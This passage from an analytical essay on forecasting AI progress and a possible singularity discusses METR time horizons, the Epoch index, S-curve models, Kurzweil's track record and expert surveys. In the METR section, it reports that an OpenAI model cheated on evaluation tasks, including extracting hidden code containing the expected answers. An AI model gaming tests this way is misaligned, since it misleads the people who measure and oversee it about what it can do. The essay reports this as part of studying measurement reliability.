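The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the average rate, which matters more the longer the forecast runs. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so once a forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past, uncertainty about the rate is the larger source of error.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted until the formula was adjusted for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. The table applies the adjusted formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for four technologies, ten years ahead. The actual cost should fall within the typical error of the forecast about two times in three.

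| Technology | Expected cost after ten years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 1/1.2 of today's | factor of 1.1 |
| Solar modules | 1/2.7 | factor of 2.1 |
| Transistors | 1/150 | factor of 3.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 1/4,400 | factor of 110 |

Transistor costs fall so fast that a forecast wrong by a factor of 3.2 is only about 2.3 years early or late. The corresponding error for DNA sequencing is more than five years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were generally less predictable, but they did not know why.

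These results support forecasting the price of computing ten or even twenty years ahead, but they somewhat overstate how well past trends predict costs. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude it. There was also some evidence that progress came more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

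The method also needs a unit that stays the same over time. A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 2010 as in 1980. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets as a bad case, because the sets improved so much that the price per set is misleading. Machine intelligence is a worse case because it has no agreed unit.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures AI models in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has each AI model attempt the same tasks, usually six times per task. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one-half.

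A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

In a January 2026 table, METR (2026) put the horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

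The doubling time depends on the trend's start date. METR's January figures give 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola when METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, although the shorter recent doubling times might suggest that growth is faster than exponential. METR also rejects an S-curve for now, because growth has not slowed and because small changes in the early data would change the curve's estimated ceiling enormously.

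Someone projecting the trend has to decide which rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on the January figures, suggests that the fast rate will not, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Companies could quickly multiply the computing power used for this while the amount was small, but once it is a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

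### From a day's work to a year's

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 7.4 doublings. The table shows when each trend, starting from February 2026, would reach a month's work (167 hours) and a year's work.

| Trend since | Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | early 2028 | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
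| 2024 | 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |

Extending either the longest or the shortest trend is defensible, but their predicted dates for AI doing a year's work are more than two years apart. Farmer and Lafond's rule gives a rough idea of how far each can be extended. The trend since 2024 had about two years of data behind it in January 2026, so from about 2028 the uncertainty about its rate outweighs all other sources of error. The trend since 2019 had about seven years of data, which moves that point to about 2033, so neither trend is much use for predicting 2045.

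These trends also depend on other trends. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If longer horizons require this growth to continue, chipmakers will have to sell nearly twenty times as much computing power per quarter in early 2030 as in late 2026. They may manage it, but the forecaster then has to predict whether enough factories and power stations will be built and whether investors will pay for them.

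Even if the forecast is right, neither late 2027 nor early 2030 would be the date of a singularity. A model that completed half of all year-long software tasks would be extraordinarily useful, but human affairs could still continue in a recognizable form. To get from that model to a singularity, a forecaster has to add several assumptions:

- Success on tidy test problems carries over to ordinary work, in which goals are vague and other people are involved.
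- The model becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised. At a 50 percent success rate, somebody has to find out which half failed.
- Its abilities include whatever limits AI research, such as choosing which questions to study.
- Faster AI research keeps accelerating itself instead of waiting for chips and experiments.
- The improvement spreads beyond software, through laboratories, factories and governments, quickly enough to transform society.

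Time horizons give some evidence about reliability, because METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success, but almost none about the last two assumptions. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model's chance of success no longer fell below one-half as tasks got longer, which could be true of a machine no more intelligent than a good team of engineers.

### What the tests can no longer measure

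METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these trends. Of the 228 tasks, 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Its estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added, removed and revised tasks for the January table, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

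METR had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40), leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress on the fast trend and two and a half years on the slow one.

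METR has since changed its tests. In September it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five AI research tasks, including a constrained version of a competition in training small language models quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger revision in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

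This gap matters most for a singularity forecast because research depends on judgment about what is worth doing. It is also the hardest to close through training, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and clear signal of success.

A Russian news report on OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that the company's agents now complete 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

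The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that the chart's level is too high for such work. Fitting a curve of METR's kind to OpenAI's two success rates gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by October, whereas METR's figure was already about 12 hours in February.

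Naam also says that the gap is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. The 50 percent figures are less discouraging, rising from 50 minutes to just over two hours in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's trend since 2024 but faster than its trend since 2019. At that pace, the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. This calculation rests on four percentages, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the agents improved more than these figures show.

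Messy tasks may therefore delay the projected dates by years without changing the shape of the curve. They could have a larger effect if judgment does not improve at a similar rate, but there are too few measurements so far to tell whether it does.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues used, has risen much more steadily than METR's time horizons. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the report on its agents.

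There are signs of a faster pace in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra in *The Epoch Brief*. Between August and October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

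The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone but clear when unreleased ones are included. So a public index may lag behind the best systems. But outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

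The scale's points are not amounts of anything, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't by itself count against an intelligence explosion, nor would an upward bend by itself count in favor of one. As with chess ratings, a steady rise can represent exponential growth.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each threefold gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms corresponds to 7 points on the index, so 14 points a year would correspond to a ninefold gain every year. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration requires knowing how much extra research each point makes possible, which the index does not measure.

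Benchmarks also have a maximum score. A model slightly too good for the hardest test and a model a thousand times too good would both get that score, and no method of combining scores could distinguish them. Epoch can add harder tests, but only after someone writes them. Real runaway growth could therefore appear on the index as a short rise followed by a flat line.

Changes in slope still provide some information as long as the scale stays the same. If scores on the same tests rise twice as fast as before, something has sped up. But *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in Epoch's statistical method, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

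### A forecast that AI would slow after 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (February 2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s. Each curve has its own ceiling, speed and midpoint, where growth is fastest. They put the midpoint of the present wave, deep learning, in mid-2024 and expect the wave to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude, contrary to most of the forecasts above, that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

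Jin and colleagues mainly use yearly counts of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The sum of S-curves explained 99.96 percent of the variation in the total, compared with 94.5 percent for a single exponential. They say this strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But they also tried an accelerating, oscillating formula with a built-in critical date, of the type Johansen and Sornette had used for population, and it explained 99.95 percent. Its average percentage error was 15 percent, compared with 3 percent for the sum of S-curves, but a difference of this kind does not seem enough to show whether growth will level off or reach a singularity.

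The midpoint is also uncertain because it falls just after the last year of data, so the predicted slowdown is extrapolated from a period when growth was still speeding up. Separate fits to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them give midpoints of 2017, 2022 and 2021, all earlier than the midpoint for the total. Their ceilings for the current wave add up to about 1,190 systems, compared with 1,665 in the fit to the total. Some systems may belong to none of the three groups, but the discrepancy suggests that a modest change in the data would change the forecast.

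Later measurements don't support the idea that AI's abilities were improving fastest in 2024. The Epoch index has risen at least as quickly since, and METR's time horizons grew from about one hour to about twelve between early 2025 and early 2026. This doesn't refute the fitted curve, because the curve counts notable models and doesn't measure their abilities. A year with fewer notable models could still bring a larger improvement than the year before.

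The curve also doesn't predict much of a slowdown yet. Its formula implies that new systems should appear in late 2026 at about 92 percent of the peak rate, and ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide a drop that small. The rate falls to about 68 percent of the peak in 2030 and 30 percent in 2035, so the early 2030s will properly test the count.

The broader conclusion will be harder to test because of the exception for a fundamental breakthrough, so if progress continues, defenders of the model can say that a new wave has begun. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as several S-curves added together, much as Kurzweil did. To predict when AI will slow down, Jin and colleagues would have to know when the next S-curve will start and how high it will go, and their counts of past systems contain no information about either.

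## Forecasting records and expert surveys

People who work on AI may know things that a count of past systems leaves out, such as which new methods look promising and which have stalled. A forecaster could ask them when machines will match human abilities. How much to trust their answers depends partly on how earlier forecasts turned out. Henry Adams's date of 1921 and von Foerster's of 2026 both failed, but people remember them because they were so bold, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

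### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median date for a group. If a prediction gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

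Experts, such as AI researchers and software developers, made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and other amateurs made the other 33. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Both groups favored the same time frame, with 34 percent of the experts and 39 percent of the amateurs putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

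Fifteen of the predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied had failed by 2012, and their time horizons were about as long as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added any value. They could not compare the accuracy of experts and non-experts, though, because human-level AI had not arrived. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, since a prediction made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence of unreliability, because if two predicted dates are fifty years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more.

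According to research on expertise, experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns this the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 2045 may retire before learning it. The only condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list that clearly favors AI predictions is that everybody expects some errors.

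*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes work that takes "grind", such as finishing a video game, from work that takes insight, such as proving a famous conjecture. Managers can schedule grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when a conjecture will be proved. The first of the paper's five cases is the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. They treated a problem that needed insights as one that needed a few months of work.

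### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made far more predictions with specific dates than most futurists, which lets other people check them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the same predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. Another 34 people later rated the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports the results.

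| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining 12 percent in Kurzweil's own row are predictions he called partly correct. In the other rows the remainder is "cannot decide".

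Part of the gap comes from Kurzweil's rule for near misses. He counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, and his predictions were for whole decades rather than single years. He would apply the same rule to his best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, on which he has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil writes that if a computer passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct. This rule is fair for judging a general outlook but not for judging a predicted date.

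Without the near misses his score would still be 78 percent, so most of the gap must come from how he read the predictions. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also counted the printer on a person's desk to support his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

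The volunteers' scores also have problems. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, which was false, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true but took no foresight. Armstrong thinks that even 30 percent is much better than chance. That is probably right for such specific statements, but nobody has measured what an informed reader in 1999 would have scored. Among the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave their best rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. The five statements they unanimously rejected were all about virtual reality.

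In *futurist predictions*, Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7 percent accurate. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mainly because Caplan makes very cautious predictions and bets against other people's bold ones. An accuracy percentage therefore means little unless we know how bold the predictions were. Luu's example of a moving date is more informative. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so over 15 years the date had moved 18 years later. He has not moved his dates for human-level AI and the singularity.

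Kurzweil says his most important predictions are the ones implied by his graphs of computing power. These have been more accurate than his predictions about how people would use computers. A singularity would be a change in human affairs, so a prediction of one belongs with the second kind.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts from many people would be better evidence than Kurzweil's alone. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, or can't be checked because the necessary information is no longer available. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems by writing the questions himself. Between 1984 and 2003, 284 experts gave him about 28,000 forecasts of political and economic events, most of them looking five years ahead or less.

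Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject the common summary of the result, that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts. The experts did struggle to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. Their accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead. But the main project had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile.

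In a small side project in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely particular countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over longer horizons on the topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

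Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions that would give forecasters a fair chance, about conditions that change in only 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They also warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry. Specialists knew what to look for because several countries had already built nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has observed a country approaching a singularity.

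The same paper describes a consistency test that can be applied without waiting decades. If an event has a 1 percent chance each year, independently of other years, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. People tend to underestimate how fast such chances add up. Someone who gives a singularity a 3 percent chance in each of the next 34 years is implying a chance of about 64 percent over the whole period, so they contradict themselves if they also put that chance at 20 percent. Passing the test shows only that the probabilities are consistent with each other, and they could still all be ten times too high.

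### What current forecasters expect

Most surveys concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something like it, and each has its own definition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption. In its 2023 survey, the median answer was an even chance by 2047, a result also reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024, the date for an even chance was 2042.

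The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. In 2026 it asked the panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. Two of its questions are about general AI. The "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The "general" system must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car.

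| Source | Asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most human jobs | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Dec. 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general system | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General system | 2032 |

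The institute's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050, so their even-odds date would be later.

Three of these dates were 24, 18 and 24 years away when forecasters gave them, which is also in or close to the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular. If forecasters chose such dates only out of habit, the dates should get a year later every year. Instead, AI Impacts' date moved five years earlier in little more than a year. The Metaculus date for a general system, which was still around the middle of the century in 2021, has moved further. Quick revision can be a good sign, because forecasters should respond to evidence, and the AI of 2021 was far weaker. But it also means that the forecasters of 2021 would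 have been wrong to put much confidence in their date, and today's forecasters have not yet shown that theirs will last any longer.

None of these questions is about a singularity. A machine could pass Metaculus's tests while human affairs continued much as before. Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Electricity, which was such a technology, changed nearly everything people do over several decades, but it is not usually called a singularity.

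### Too slow and too fast

Experts have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at about 9 percent and superforecasters at about 2 percent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. A single result is weak evidence, but in 2026 the institute said that benchmark results in general suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

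Other forecasters have expected too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When they later graded the predictions that had come due, they found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In a subsequent grading, the figure was nearer 75 percent. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years and one month at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or two years and eight months at 75 percent.

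Like Kurzweil, they graded their own predictions, but they used a better method. Grading by pace shows how late a prediction is, which the label "essentially correct" hides. However, they could grade only the early part of the scenario, which consists mostly of better models, larger budgets and more computing power. A forecaster could be nearly right about 2025 and 2026 and still be completely wrong about the later part, in which AI research speeds itself up enormously.

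The errors run in both directions, so readers cannot correct for them by shifting every forecast the same way. Experts underestimated test scores, but moving every date earlier to compensate would also move the dates in *AI 2027* earlier, and those were already too early.

### Who answers, and what they have read

The wording of a question can change a forecast by more than most experts disagree with each other. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The respondents evidently had no settled forecast. They probably worked one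 out on the spot and imagined different things depending on the wording.

Experts who answer the same question can differ widely. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30 percent or less. A reader who sees only the median may take it for a consensus.

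People who think AGI is a silly topic may not answer surveys about it. Only 31 percent of the people Müller and Bostrom approached replied, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. If 60 percent of those who replied expected AGI by 2050 but only 20 percent of the others did, the share among everyone approached would be about 32 percent. Nobody knows what the others would have answered, so the size of the bias is unknown. AI Impacts reduces the problem by inviting people based on their publications, but most of them don't reply either.

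Fisher and Severini raise a deeper objection to Bostrom's use of such polls in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a singularity and relies on expert surveys for his dates. But the idea of a coming singularity was already widespread among AI researchers, and perhaps especially among those polled. If the respondents got their dates from Vinge and Kurzweil, the survey data Bostrom relies on reflect the same arguments he rejected.

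Fisher and Severini call this likely, though they don't measure it. Müller and Bostrom's results allow a rough check. Participants at a conference on AGI, where singularity ideas were most common, gave a median date of 2040. Members of the Greek AI association and a group of the most cited AI researchers both gave 2050. The conference participants expected AGI sooner, as we would expect if the objection were right, but only by ten years. The other two groups either had other reasons for their dates or had absorbed the same ideas less directly. We can't tell which from the poll, because it asked for dates, not reasons.

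The origin of a belief also doesn't make it false. Researchers may have read Kurzweil, checked his argument against what they knew and found it sound. The objection shows only that agreement among people with the same sources is not independent evidence. Tetlock and colleagues expect averaging to improve forecasts when people make random mistakes, because those cancel out, but a mistake that everyone shares stays in the average however many people take part. Shared sources are a problem for current forecasts too, even if nobody reads Kurzweil any more. Someone who cites METR's time horizons, an expert survey and Metaculus as three reasons to expect AGI soon may have only one, because the experts and the Metaculus forecasters have all seen METR's chart.

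### Probabilities for something new

A forecaster may reply that it is still reasonable to give a probability. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the steepness of the slope, the depth of the foundation, the type of soil and the severity of storms. These estimates don't depend on a law of history, and a homeowner would be foolish to ignore them.

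This is a good answer to the claim that a forecast needs a law behind it. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, since a government that makes no plans for a singularity is acting as if the chance were low. But Deutsch's objection still applies to a singularity forecast, because there are no earlier singularities to check it against, whereas engineers can check their estimates against many hillsides, including some that collapsed.

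A good record on ordinary questions lends some support to a forecaster's long-run predictions. It shows that the forecaster weighs evidence carefully, doesn't overreact to news and is neither too confident nor too cautious, which helps on any question. Knowledge of causes may carry over less well. Someone who has predicted AI test scores accurately for five years has learned how scores respond to money and computing power. But none of those predictions depended on what happens when machines do all the research, so the record can't show whether the forecaster is right about that.

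Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on questions that divide them and then stake their reputations on the answers. People who expect a singularity by 2045 and people who don't could do this now. Test scores in 2028 wouldn't help show which side is right if both sides expect the same scores. A better question is how much AI research speeds up while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same, because the two sides should give different answers.
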